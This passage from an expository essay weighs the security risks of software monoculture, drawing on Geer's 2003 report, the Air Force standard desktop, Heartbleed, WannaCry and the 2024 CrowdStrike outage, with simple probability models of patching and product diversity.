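An outbreak on 1,200 machines is not a national emergency, so Geer presumably had in mind a second, much higher threshold at which a society suffers. Slammer shows how hard it is to say where that threshold lies. Fisher reported that Scott Charney of Microsoft told the Boston audience that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the Internet and still slowed the network measurably. If so few machines could do that, Charney argued, operating systems would have to be split "not into two but into millions". The database software that Slammer attacked was not a monoculture by market share,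 though perhaps it was one by its effects. If people can locate the threshold only from the damage, it is little use to someone deciding what software to buy.

### Birman and Schneider's definition

Birman and Schneider needed a definition that a buyer could apply for the workshop they ran for the Air Force. According to Schneider, a monoculture exists where most systems use "apparently identical software components" for at least some of their services. The systems can all be on a single organisation's network, and they need to share only a component, such as a mail program. Schneider and Lala (2009) define a monoculture more simply as a large fraction of computers running the same software.

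An administrator can check this by listing the installed software, without waiting for an attack. But the danger comes from flaws, which the list doesn't show. Birman and Schneider recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, meaning random internal differences between copies of a program that still do the same job. An exploit that works on one copy may then fail on another. Those copies still form a monoculture under their definition, which is why it includes the word "apparently". Under Geer's definition, random differences that stopped an exploit from working on most machines would end the monoculture, at least for that exploit.

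### Firewalls, protocols and a shared compiler

Birman and Schneider would call two Windows machines with the flaw that Blaster used a monoculture even if they sat behind different firewalls, but Ranum would not. If one firewall blocks the connections Blaster needs and the other lets them through, the worm can infect only one machine. But it can infect both if an employee plugs in an infected laptop behind each firewall. Security software can also be the way in. The Witty worm of 2004 attacked a flaw in a security product, so it endangered that product's customers but not Windows users with another brand. It is similarly unclear whether two companies that run the same AI model behind different filters form a monoculture.

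Protocols divided the two sides more sharply. Geer thought it was a confusion to call a protocol a monoculture, because only implementations, the programs that carry out a protocol, can be monocultures. His example was TCP, the set of rules by which computers split data into numbered packets and confirm that they have arrived. If TCP were a monoculture and monocultures were bad, he argued, nothing would still be working. Birman and Schneider's workshop concluded that every successful standard is a form of monoculture, because attackers have good reason to study anything so widespread. The workshop was especially worried about JavaScript and AJAX, web technologies that let a page or a web-based e-mail service run code on the reader's machine. Because such standards work across different platforms, it thought they could become a greater long-term threat than Windows on the desktop.

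*Risks of Monoculture* gives an example that Geer's rule can't handle. To open a TCP connection, one computer sends a request, and the other replies and sets aside some memory while it waits for confirmation. In a SYN flood, the attacker keeps sending requests without confirming any, until the memory runs out. This works against any program that follows the original rules, whoever wrote it, so a mixture of operating systems is no defence. A buffer overflow, in which overlong input overwrites neighbouring memory, is usually a mistake in one maker's code, so a mixture can help. TCP is therefore a monoculture for SYN floods but not for an overflow in Microsoft's version of it.

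Geer was still right about the more common case. A week after the 2003 report appeared, Bill Sommerfeld argued in a mailing-list thread, also called *Monoculture*, that most exploitable problems come from implementation errors. He added that having many protocols has a risk too, because programmers have less time to implement each one well.

Geer's speech helps explain why systems that depend on shared protocols have survived. All known life shares the same basic metabolism, he said, and the genes for it are the best protected that organisms have. A shared protocol can last in the same way if it is simple and people guard it carefully. Schneier accepted in 2010 that some monoculture of this kind is unavoidable, because a computer too different from the others could not connect to the Internet.

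Geer did discuss one case in which a protocol went wrong. Attackers had exploited flaws in equipment that used SNMP, a protocol for monitoring and controlling network devices. SNMP messages follow a notation called ASN.1, and programmers use an ASN.1 compiler to generate the code that reads and writes them. Geer claimed that the notation was so complicated that virtually the whole world relied on a single compiler. He didn't name the compiler or give any evidence, so he may have been exaggerating. If he was right, competing manufacturers were selling equipment that contained the same code, which none of them had written. The complexity of the standard would then have caused a monoculture in the code that implemented it, which a survey of brands would not have revealed.

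### Heartbleed

A much better documented case came in April 2014. OpenSSL is a free library of code that many programs use to encrypt their connections under a protocol called TLS. Its optional heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection is alive by sending a short message and getting it back. The sender also states the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory. According to Netcraft, an Internet research company, this data could include private keys that an attacker could use to decrypt a site's traffic or impersonate the site.

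The flaw affected products from different suppliers. CERT/CC (2014), which coordinates warnings about software flaws, listed affected software from Debian, a version of Linux, and from Extreme Networks, a maker of network equipment. *The Heartbleed Bug*, the website that publicised the flaw, warned that it could also affect mail servers, networked appliances and programs on users' own computers. Even a company that bought from several suppliers could have had the same flaw in all their products. Microsoft's own TLS code did not contain the flaw, so an organisation that used only this code for its encrypted connections was safe from it.

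Measures of how widespread Heartbleed was differ, but they can all be right because they describe different populations at different times. Apache and nginx, the best-known web servers that used OpenSSL, together ran over 66 percent of active websites. But many of those sites did not use encryption or had the heartbeat feature switched off, and Netcraft found it enabled on only 17.5 percent of sites with encrypted connections. Dark Reading's *More Than A Half-Million Servers Exposed To Heartbleed Flaw* (2014) reported a scan by Robert Graham of Errata Security, who found about 600,000 vulnerable machines out of 28 million, or roughly 2 percent, although some administrators had already installed the fix. Among the million most popular websites, an estimated 24 to 55 percent of those with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first.

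Geer thought Heartbleed was not widespread enough to make an "Internet-scale monoculture", though its costs were substantial. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, he called it a common mode failure, in which a single fault brings down things that people had treated as independent. He also wrote that the monoculture problem in critical infrastructure had moved from Windows to small devices and the chips inside them. His example was home and small-business routers, most of which were sold with software that was years out of date and could not be upgraded.

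### Measuring exposure instead of market share

These cases are easier to classify by a flaw's exposure, which is the fraction of machines in a population that have the flaw and that an attacker can reach through it. This measure keeps Geer's emphasis on common vulnerability and accounts for Ranum's firewalls, which can block an attacker from reaching flawed machines. A monoculture is then a population in which some flaw has a high exposure, and how high is too high depends on how many machines a service can lose and still work.

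Market share is a poor measure of monoculture because it can be too high or too low. Windows' 94 percent share was only an upper limit on the proportion of computers that a flaw in Windows itself could affect. When products share a component, market share can greatly understate the exposure. If ten manufacturers each have 10 percent of a market and all use the same library, a flaw in the library can expose every customer, even though each manufacturer is far below a 50 percent cap.

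Nobody can count the machines affected by an undiscovered flaw. A list of shared components, of the kind Birman and Schneider's definition calls for, gives a rough upper limit on how many machines a flaw in those components could affect, but it misses weaknesses that come from people. Coffee (2006), in *There's More than One Monoculture*, argued that the Morris worm of 1988 had exploited a monoculture of "pervasive carelessness". Besides a buffer overflow, the worm used obvious passwords and a debugging mode that administrators had left on in the mail program sendmail.

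Coffee's example of careless users describes a shared weakness, because guessing obvious passwords can work on any operating system. The example of careless programmers is different. Two programmers who each write a buffer overflow have made the same kind of mistake, but an attacker normally needs a separate exploit for each.

### How far the comparison with crops goes

Schneier's standard example was the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single disease destroyed a crop that consisted almost entirely of one variety. In Boston, Geer went much further, proposing as a null hypothesis that the lessons of nature apply to computing and saying that anyone who disagreed had to prove otherwise. That puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a comparison with potatoes can suggest what to look for in computers, but researchers still have to check whether it is there.

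Mike Gunderloy, a software developer, replied in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* that "computers are not potatoes". A farmer can do nothing for a blighted crop, he wrote, whereas programmers start work on a patch as soon as a worm appears. The difference is real, but his example was Slammer, a worm that appeared after a patch for it already existed. Geer had also cited a finding by the security company Qualys that patching follows a half-life. In each successive period, people fix half of the machines that are still vulnerable, so some always remain.

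Gunderloy also argued that Apache, sendmail and BIND, which handles Internet addresses, were extremely common and had not suffered similar worms. He was wrong about sendmail, as the Morris worm shows. He was also wrong about Apache, because the Slapper worm had spread in 2002 among Linux machines running it, through an earlier flaw in OpenSSL. But he was right that popularity alone does not produce an epidemic, since there must also be a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it.

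Another difference between computer and crop monocultures is that computers face intelligent attackers. Charney had argued before the debate that computer attackers think, while germs mutate at random. Geer answered that mutation in nature is not random either, which most biologists would dispute, and that an intelligent enemy merely speeds up evolution. *Risks of Monoculture* gives a better answer, that attackers who can choose their targets will choose the most common system because the results are more spectacular. In this respect, a computer monoculture is more vulnerable than a potato field. But an intelligent attacker, unlike potato blight, can also deliberately learn to attack a second system, so a mixture may protect computers less than it protects crops.

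One of Geer's examples supports Ranum's argument. Geer said that the *E. coli* bacteria in a person's gut belong to one species but are not a monoculture, because perhaps 1 percent are mutants and some would probably survive any one threat. If small variations can keep a species of bacteria from being a monoculture, then differences in settings and patches might do the same for Windows. However, the surviving bacteria can repopulate the gut, while a power company left with 1 percent of its computers would have a harder time recovering.

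## The case for uniformity: configuration and patching

One can accept that a single flaw could expose most Windows users and still think that uniformity makes them safer. On this view, most break-ins exploit a wrong setting or a missing patch rather than a new flaw, and experts who can prevent these mistakes are scarce. If every machine in an organisation has the same set-up, a few experts can design it once, test each patch once and send it everywhere within days. A mixed network spreads the same experts over several systems, so more mistakes remain and patches take longer. Uniformity therefore reduces the number of successful attacks, even if the worst one could do more damage.

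The report's critics each made part of this argument. Aucsmith, in his half of *Monoculture*, wrote mostly about cost. Companies standardise to spend less on buying, running and maintaining computers, and many have written their own applications, which they would have to rewrite for every extra platform. These savings don't settle whether a mixed network is safer. Gartenberg denied that it is. He told InternetNews that businesses should install patches promptly, put a firewall on each machine, and add a second operating system only when it is useful enough to justify the expense, as Macs might be for a particular job. Blaster gave this advice some support. According to RedMonk, organisations that had installed the patch were safe from it, and those with firewalls on individual machines as well as at the edge of the network fared fairly well.

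Gunderloy based his argument in ADTmag on the scarcity of experts. He asked whether an IT department could secure eight different web servers and five databases better than one of each. Even two of each would stretch a small department, though nobody had proposed as many as he described.

Bruce Schneier made the same point in 2010, in one of his three objections to the report he had signed. He wrote that running half Windows and half Linux would not cost twice as much, because some of the knowledge carries over, but he thought one system locked down by experts was "far more secure" than two systems run by people who knew them less well. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he had called monoculture cheaper but less secure. Both statements can be true if a well-run mixture is more secure than a well-run monoculture but few organisations can run a mixture well.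 Andre Gold, director of information security at Continental Airlines, told eWeek that the airline had considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003, and that the decision "came down to economics" because each system would need its own specialists.

Geer granted much of this in *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007). He wrote that identical machines might be easy enough to manage that automation could handle all of them, including their security. He also wrote that large systems come with some 500 settings, and that administrators leave more than 90 percent of them at their defaults because nobody knows what changing them would do. That is a good reason to have experts choose the settings once for everybody. But Geer argued that identical machines need flawless protection, because otherwise they all fail together.

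### The Air Force workshop

By 2007 the US Air Force was restricting purchases so that every new desktop computer would run virtually the same versions of an operating system and a set of applications. The office of its chief information officer asked for the workshop that Birman and Schneider led that October, with 18 speakers from universities and industry, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. They considered only security, not the savings in training and maintenance, and advised the Air Force to go ahead.

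Schneider's report on the workshop divides attacks into three classes, according to who made the mistake that the attacker uses:

| Class | Whose mistake | Effect of uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | The administrator or user who set up the machine or installed software on it | Fewer mistakes, because experts can build one careful set-up |
| Technology attack | The maker of the software, in its design or programming | More damage, because every machine has the same error |
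| Trust attack | The designer of the network, who let one machine trust another too far | Fewer ways in than a mixed network offers |

Setting up a computer securely is hard. In a varied network, the report says, every machine is "a world unto itself", and administrators are unlikely to get all of them right. Suppose they set up 100 machines separately, with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake on each. The chance of at least one mistake is 63 percent. If they instead copy one set-up to all 100 machines, again with a 1 percent chance of a mistake, there is a 99 percent chance that every machine is sound and a 1 percent chance that every machine is vulnerable. The average number of vulnerable machines is one in both cases. The single set-up is much better if an attacker needs only one way into the network, but separate set-ups are better if a service can survive as long as half its machines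 work, because 50 independent mistakes will practically never happen. Having experts design the single set-up makes a mistake in it less likely.

The workshop expected that once attackers could no longer find machines with bad settings, they would look for errors in Windows itself and in the programs that ran on it. An attack that exploited one of these errors would work on every machine, so the danger would grow as the policy succeeded. To limit it, the participants wanted the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which arranged parts of the operating system differently in memory on each machine, and to press application makers to do something similar.

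The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but they saw no data. The report says that the National Security Agency probably had the figures and that researchers without access to secret information did not know how common each class was. The recommendation depends on those figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a uniform set-up prevents 80 percent of successful configuration attacks but doubles the number of successful technology attacks. The total falls only if configuration attacks were more than about 56 percent of successful attacks to begin with.

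Even good figures would have left some doubt. As the report points out, a hostile government is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one works. A count of past attacks therefore shows what attackers have needed to do, which may be much less than they can do.

### Patching times before and after

The Air Force had wanted fewer configurations for some years, partly because it could not test patches on all the ones it had. Route Fifty's *Patch Work* (2003) describes a nine-member team that checked each new patch for conflicts with other software, scored the risk and published the result so that administrators could decide whether to install the patch. The Air Force ran hundreds of different systems, too many for the team to reproduce on its test machines.

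John Gilligan, then the Air Force's chief information officer, merged 38 contracts for Microsoft software and nine support contracts into two agreements covering the whole service. The Air Force planned to replace thousands of configurations with three. According to iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*, Gilligan expected this to save more than $100 million over six years.

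*Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007) describes a standard desktop that combined Windows XP and Office with a few core programs such as antivirus software. The firewall was on, and ordinary users didn't have the administrator rights needed to install software or change the system. The National Security Agency, Microsoft and the armed services helped choose the settings. Manufacturers installed the package before delivering a computer, and the Air Force updated it every quarter.

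By April 2007 more than 425,000 of the Air Force's 510,198 PCs, or 83 percent, used the package. The same slides also give a figure of 92 percent, which probably excludes the roughly 50,000 PCs with approved exceptions, since 425,000 is 92 percent of the rest. Most of the incompatible applications required users to have administrator rights or wrote to parts of Windows that the standard set-up protected, so some of the exempt PCs probably kept permissions that make attacks easier.

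The programme's best-known result is that the Air Force cut the time it took to install a patch from 57 days to less than 72 hours. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) reported the figure from a paper by five security experts, who called the standard desktop and its federal successor the most significant success in federal cybersecurity so far. Gilligan was one of the five, so he was judging his own project.

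Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, a later chief information officer, claimed an even larger improvement in patching time, from 57 days to a day and a half. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*, he explained that patching had been slow because technicians had to work on each computer by hand, and that it was now faster "because we have put standard configurations in place and you can do it remotely". These are separate changes, and remote installation would also have saved a lot of time on a mixed network, though somebody would still have had to test the patch on each kind of system. Neither Peterson nor the five experts separated the two effects, so the figures show how quickly a well-managed uniform network can be patched, but not how much of that speed is due to uniformity or whether there were fewer break-ins.

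### The federal configuration

In March 2007 the White House's Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to adopt a version of the Air Force's settings by February 2008. The first full version of this Federal Desktop Core Configuration had 674 settings for Windows XP and Vista, such as the minimum password length and what the firewall should record.

In *Information Security* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that none of 24 major agencies had applied every setting to every computer. Each had chosen its own subset, and some had departed from a fifth of the settings. Some settings stopped older programs or printers from working, and others blocked legitimate government websites. The agencies also had to submit their plans about three months before they saw the settings.

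Some agencies did not know how fully they complied. Inspectors at the Department of the Interior found that its computers followed 68 percent of the settings on average, which differed from what the department had told GAO. They also found 323 deviations that nobody had approved under the department's rules. Tests at three other agencies showed that they had applied more of the policy than they had reported.

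Ranum predicted in 2003 that no large population of computers would ever have an identical set-up, and even a federal order did not produce one. The agencies' departures from the required settings lost them some of the benefit of uniformity while adding little of the protection that diversity can offer. All 23 agencies that gave GAO a list of their departures had made some settings less strict, and only seven had also made any stricter. Eleven had departed from the rule on password length, but a worm that exploits an error in Windows usually works just as well on a machine with a short password.

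GAO found signs that the policy helped. Agencies could install patches sooner because they had fewer setups to test them on. Officials at two agencies credited the settings with protecting their computers from recent infections. But neither the Office of Management and Budget nor the agencies had measured how far the policy achieved its two purposes, reducing attacks and reducing costs.

The federal experience also helps show how much work a second standard system would take. According to Heitkamp, representatives of the armed services spent over 5,000 hours in joint meetings to agree on their settings. That is about two and a half years of one person's work, which is very little for more than half a million computers. Adapting old applications, testing patches and training staff afterwards would take more work. Schneier's objection is therefore strongest for a small company, which may not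 have even one expert, and weaker for a government or a large bank, which can afford experts in two systems.

### Patching as a half-life

If patching follows the half-life that Geer cited in Boston, and the half-life is *h* days, the share of machines still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Take an organisation with a half-life of 30 days and another, better run, with a half-life of 3 days:

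| When the attack comes | Exposed, half-life of 30 days | Exposed, half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is a patch | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Day 2 | 95 percent | 63 percent |
| Day 14 | 72 percent | 4 percent |
| Day 59 | 26 percent | Practically none |
| Day 180 | 2 percent | Practically none |

Quick patching makes the most difference in the middle of the table. On day 14 it cuts the share of exposed machines from 72 percent to 4 percent, a very good result for a well-run uniform network. On a network the size of the Air Force's, 4 percent is still about 20,000 computers. The formula also underestimates exposure to late attacks, because some owners never install patches.

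The half-life implied by the Air Force's 57 days depends on what that figure measured. If it was the time needed to patch 99 percent of the machines, the half-life was about 9 days, and 32 percent would still have been exposed on day 14. If it was the time needed to patch half of them, the half-life was 57 days, and 84 percent would still have been exposed on day 14.

Both organisations are completely exposed to an unknown flaw. "It is the unknown vulnerabilities against which we bet when we choose monoculture", Geer said in Boston. He thought there were plenty of them. After part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked in February 2004, people found vulnerabilities in it within a week, and Geer concluded that several national laboratories must have found those and others long before. He also cited the Witty worm, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was announced and started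 from over a hundred places at once. He thought the worm was too well written for its author to have begun only after the announcement. Two years later he told eWeek, "We've committed all our eggs to a basket named patch management".

How much this should worry a defender depends on how long attackers know of a flaw before the software's maker does. After a patch comes out, the average machine stays exposed for about 1.44 times the half-life, which is 43 days in the slow organisation and 4 in the fast one. If attackers learn of the flaw only when the patch appears, the fast organisation's exposure is 90 percent shorter. If they have already been using the flaw secretly for 300 days, total exposure is 343 days in the slow organisation and 304 in the fast one, a difference of only 11 percent.

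Configuration is the other half of the case for uniformity. Careful configuration can protect a machine from a flaw that nobody has reported, if the experts happened to switch off the feature that contains it or block outsiders from reaching it. A standard desktop without administrator rights limits what an attacker can do after getting in. Geer's 100 percent is the right figure for patching alone, but an upper limit for a machine that experts have locked down.

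### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them, began spreading among Windows computers on 12 May 2017. It disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations around the world. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploited on 14 March, 59 days earlier. An organisation whose unpatched machines had a half-life of 30 days would still have had a quarter of its machines exposed when the worm appeared, while one with a half-life of 3 days would have had almost none. If the Air Force's old figure of 57 days was the time it needed to finish patching, it would have finished two days before the worm began to spread, even at that pace.

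Configuration mattered too. The flaw WannaCry exploited was in an old version of the Windows file-sharing protocol that most organisations no longer needed. Microsoft had been urging administrators to switch that version off, and those who had done so were safe from WannaCry's method of spreading even without the patch. In a standardised network, one team could have switched it off on every computer.

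The exploit's origin weakens what would otherwise be a strong example for critics of the 2003 report. Microsoft said the exploit was among those stolen from the National Security Agency, and an anonymous group had published it in April. Before 14 March, whoever had it could have used it against practically any Windows machine whose file sharing they could reach, and prompt patching would not have helped. Geer had suspected much the same in 2004 when he spoke of national laboratories. A spy agency does not want to start an epidemic, so that long period of exposure produced no outbreak to count.

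Fast patching was therefore enough against the criminals of May 2017 but no use against an intelligence service a year earlier. This is strong support for a single well-maintained system in an organisation that mainly fears ransom demands, but it is less reassuring for a defence ministry.

By the time of WannaCry, the Air Force had become even faster. Weggeman (2017), in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described a commercial product called Tanium that the Air Force had installed on nearly 600,000 machines. It let operators find and deal with vulnerabilities in seconds or minutes, where earlier tools had taken days or weeks. The Air Force considered it a major success in defending its network. But all of these machines now shared a program that could change them within minutes, so an attacker who gained control of it, or an employee who made a mistake with it, could do damage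 just as quickly.

### The CrowdStrike update

A mistake of this kind happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside the operating system and watches for attacks. The company frequently sends Falcon small files describing new attacks. That morning it sent a faulty file, and Windows computers crashed when Falcon read it.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

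The workshop's three classes do not cover this failure because there was no attacker. The cause was the kind of central channel that advocates of uniformity recommend, which lets experts update every machine almost at once. It was so fast that millions of computers had the file before anybody could see what it did. Some customers had deliberately chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would discover any problems first, but they still received the file because CrowdStrike treated it as data rather than as a new version of the program.

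Slow updates carry their own risk, since the machines that WannaCry infected lacked a patch that was two months old. CrowdStrike's remedy was to release such files in stages. If it had sent the file first to 1 percent of the machines that crashed and waited an hour, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have to wait an hour longer for protection. That delay is trivial when attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, but it could be serious if they need less than a day.

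### When exploits come faster

Attackers may now need much less time to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In May 2026 Security Magazine reported that American officials were considering a three-day deadline for fixing critical vulnerabilities in government systems, instead of the usual two to three weeks (Alger, 2026). The proposal came soon after the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI whose abilities had raised fears of faster attacks. The article quotes Matthew Hartman, an executive at the security firm Merlin Group, who said that AI was speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and that work which used to take skilled attackers weeks "can now happen in hours". His opinion is informed, but he gives no measurements, and the proposed deadline shows only that officials take the possibility seriously.

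One reason to believe him is that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch to work out what the maker changed and how to attack unpatched machines. This used to require a skilled person's time. A model that can do the comparison would shorten the period between the patch and the first exploit, even if it never discovered a flaw by itself.

The Air Force claimed in 2007 to have achieved a patching time of about three days, so a large network with few set-ups could meet the proposed three-day deadline. An agency that has to test each patch on hundreds of systems would find it much harder. To that extent, faster exploits strengthen the case for uniformity.

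But the advantage nearly disappears if exploits arrive within hours. With an exploit six hours after the patch, a half-life of three days leaves 94 percent of machines exposed, and a half-life of a day and a half leaves 89 percent. To reduce that to 2 percent, an organisation would need a half-life of one hour. That leaves almost no time to test the patch, and it would recreate the conditions in which CrowdStrike's file did its damage.

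AI systems that find new flaws could make a monoculture safer or more dangerous, depending on who uses them first. If the makers of common software do, they can remove many flaws before attackers learn of them, and a single correction to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. If attackers use them first, they will have more unknown flaws, and the most common software will be the obvious place to look, as Geer feared. Makers have an advantage because they have the source code and decide when to announce a flaw. But flaws that AI finds in devices nobody can update, such as the old routers Geer worried about after Heartbleed, will stay open.

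The same systems might also weaken the critics' premise that expertise is scarce. Schneier's second objection assumes that if an organisation runs two operating systems, its administrators will know each less well. If an AI assistant could configure Linux and Windows equally well and test every patch on both, running two systems would cost less, and Gold's calculation at Continental Airlines might change. The second system might still not add much security.

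## How much protection a mix of products gives

A second operating system helps only if attackers cannot easily break both. Scott Charney, Microsoft's security strategist, argued in his 2004 debate with Geer that they could. In a world split evenly between Windows and Linux, he said, an attacker who wanted to bring down the Internet could write one worm with an exploit for each system, or release two worms at the same time. The Morris worm of 1988 had already carried separate code for two makes of computer. Such attacks were a second reason, besides Slammer, for his remark about splitting operating systems into millions. Fisher reported that Charney also objected to "forced diversity" because he wanted the market to decide which products succeed.

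Like Aucsmith, Charney compared computers to aircraft. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes, but an order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ground the 737 would have stopped the whole airline. In Krazit's account, Charney said that companies that standardise on Microsoft accept a similar risk in return for similar savings. In 2019 the FAA grounded only the newest 737 model, the MAX, which made up about 5 percent of Southwest's fleet. The fleet was therefore less uniform than Charney's example suggests, and Ranum had made a similar point about Windows.

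Geer replied that some owners will never patch, and that their infected machines can cause havoc across the Internet. A company that runs something else, he argued, is safe from attacks aimed at the common product. "I don't care what you get," he said. "I just don't want it." A Google engineer in the audience objected that his company already ran several platforms, and an attack by Windows machines could still swamp its Unix servers and use up its bandwidth. The comparison with aircraft fails here for both sides, because a grounded 737 does not stop an Airbus from flying, but an infected computer can slow down machines that it cannot infect.

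Schneier's third objection to the report he had signed was that a company can't get much variety. South American farmers grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might choose between two operating systems or three router makers, and "two is little better than one". He added that a mixed network is less secure, because it is open to attacks on any of its components and is roughly as secure as the weakest one.

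Birman and Schneider's workshop for the Air Force explained how this happens. Networks often contain enclaves, which are groups of machines that trust each other more than they trust outsiders. In a trust attack, someone who has broken into one machine uses that trust to reach the rest. Different products have different flaws, so each product added to an enclave gives the attacker another possible way to make the first break-in. Schneider's report on the workshop listed diversity as "also a risk for tomorrow" for this reason. It recommended redesigning enclaves around least privilege, which means giving each program and machine only the access it needs. That would help a uniform enclave too.

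### Losing one system or losing all of them

Suppose a network runs *n* products on equal shares of its machines. During some period, attackers have a probability *p* of breaking each product, and success against one product makes success against another no more likely. The chance that every product survives is (1−*p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one falls is 1−(1−*p*)ⁿ. The chance that all of them fall is *p*ⁿ. Each product runs 1/*n* of the machines, so the expected share of machines lost is *n* × (1/*n*) × *p*, which is just *p*. With *p* at 20 percent:

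| Number of products | At least one falls | All fall | Expected share of machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 36 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent |
| 3 | 49 percent | 0.8 percent | 20 percent |

The column for at least one applies to someone protecting a secret. If every machine can open the same customer database, a thief needs to break only one product, so adding a second raises the risk from 20 to 36 percent. The column for all applies to a hospital that can treat patients with half its computers, where a second product cuts the risk from 20 to 4 percent. An insurer paying a fixed sum for each infected machine would expect to pay the same whatever the mix, but would face fewer years in which every customer claimed at once.

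The two sides were often arguing about different kinds of attack. Charney had sorted computer crimes into attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and said that monoculture was not really the problem in the first two. The calculation supports him, and also shows that a mixture can make theft easier. Geer was mostly talking about availability on a national scale. Perry Metzger, who had written the 2003 report with Geer, told Charney from the audience that diversity was not a panacea but did help with certain classes of problem.

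Even in a mix, though, one compromised product can be enough to make the network unavailable. A commenter called Cypherpunk, replying to Felten's account of the debate on the CITP blog, imagined a market divided equally among Windows, the Mac and Linux. If a worm on any one of them could flood the Internet, he argued, the world would be three times as vulnerable as before, and even uninfected computers would be unable to use the network. The correct multiple is about 2.4 when *p* is 20 percent, and it approaches three only when *p* is small. Felten agreed that a little diversity might make flooding more likely. He thought it would also make people somewhat less vulnerable to attacks that wipe hard disks, because those harm only the machines they infect.

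Many services are somewhere in between. If a company runs three products and needs two thirds of its machines, its service fails when at least two of the products fail. In the example, the probability of that is about 10 percent, which is half the risk of running one product but far above the 0.8 percent chance that all three fail.

Protection also depends on how the products fit together. In *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, Rich (2010) pointed out that a web application built from many languages and frameworks gets no protection from the variety, which he called false diversity, because a flaw in any one of them can usually expose the whole application. For desktop computers, he favoured a few standard set-ups, enough that one flaw would not stop everything but few enough to manage.

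### When the products are not independent

Two products may share code, or their makers may make similar mistakes, so an attacker who breaks one is more likely to break the other. If each product has probability *p* of being broken, and the correlation between the two events is *r*, the probability that both are broken is *p*² + *rp*(1−*p*). This equals *p*² when *r* is 0, as for independent products, and *p* when *r* is 1, because an attacker then breaks either both products or neither. With *p* at 20 percent and *r* at 0.5, the probability that both are broken is 12 percent, which is three times the independent figure but well below the 20 percent for a single product.

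Correlation is less harmful to someone protecting secrets, because a thief needs to compromise only one product. The chance that at least one is compromised is 2*p* minus the chance that both are, so correlation lowers it from 36 to 28 percent in the same example. A mix of very similar products gives little protection against total failure, but it adds less risk of theft than a more varied mix.

Schneier had objected that administrators running two systems would know each one less well. The same formula shows how much worse they can run them before the protection is lost. If one well-run system has a 20 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of losing both of two independent systems stays below 20 percent until the chance for each rises to 45 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 31 percent. An organisation that mainly needs to keep working can therefore gain from a second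 system even if it runs both noticeably worse. One that mainly needs to keep secrets is worse off with two systems even if it runs them equally well, and its risk grows as its administration gets worse, so it would do better to choose the single most secure product.

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They represented a network as a graph of applications, library functions and operating-system functions, with links wherever one could call or communicate with another, and simulated attackers moving through it. Diversity did not always make the whole network safer. The result depended largely on how vulnerable the alternative products were, and assuming that the products' flaws were independent overstated the effort an attacker would need. When diversity helped, it helped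 more if the designers varied several layers of software instead of one. Two defences were most effective in the simulations. One was reducing flaws or keeping exploits away from attackers. The other was blocking every connection that nobody had explicitly authorised, which is close to the workshop's remedy for trust attacks.

### Weak and strong attackers

The chance of breaking a product, *p*, depends on the attacker. An amateur might have a 2 percent chance of breaking each product and a 0.04 percent chance of breaking two independent ones, which is 50 times smaller. A government laboratory might have a 90 percent chance with each and an 81 percent chance with both. Against the laboratory, the second product is almost useless for continuity, and it raises the chance that at least one product is broken from 90 to 99 percent.

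Geer had argued in Boston that attackers in a more diverse environment would need far more skill to keep the access they already had. That is true of amateurs, who carried out most of the attacks at the time. But Geer worried most about professionals with a stock of unknown flaws. They best fit Charney's account of an attack on two platforms, so a pair of products protects least against them.

A mix of products may still help defenders catch attackers. In January 2004 Sean Gorman, a researcher at George Mason University, asked on a mailing list for network operators whether diversity was a realistic defence. One operator replied that if ten products each had 10 percent of the market, nine out of ten attempts would fail, and each failure might show up on an intrusion detection system. This would also help to protect secrets, because a thief might be detected before he found a machine he could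 break into. However, it works only if machines conceal what they run, and an attacker can often find that out before sending an exploit. The same operator thought the scenario unrealistic because of vendor lock-in.

### Testing the 50 percent cap

The 2003 report's proposed cap would have allowed two operating systems with half the machines each. The protection this would give against a worm depends on how fast the worm spreads. A worm that tries addresses at random finds vulnerable machines half as often if there are half as many, so the number of infected machines takes twice as long to double.

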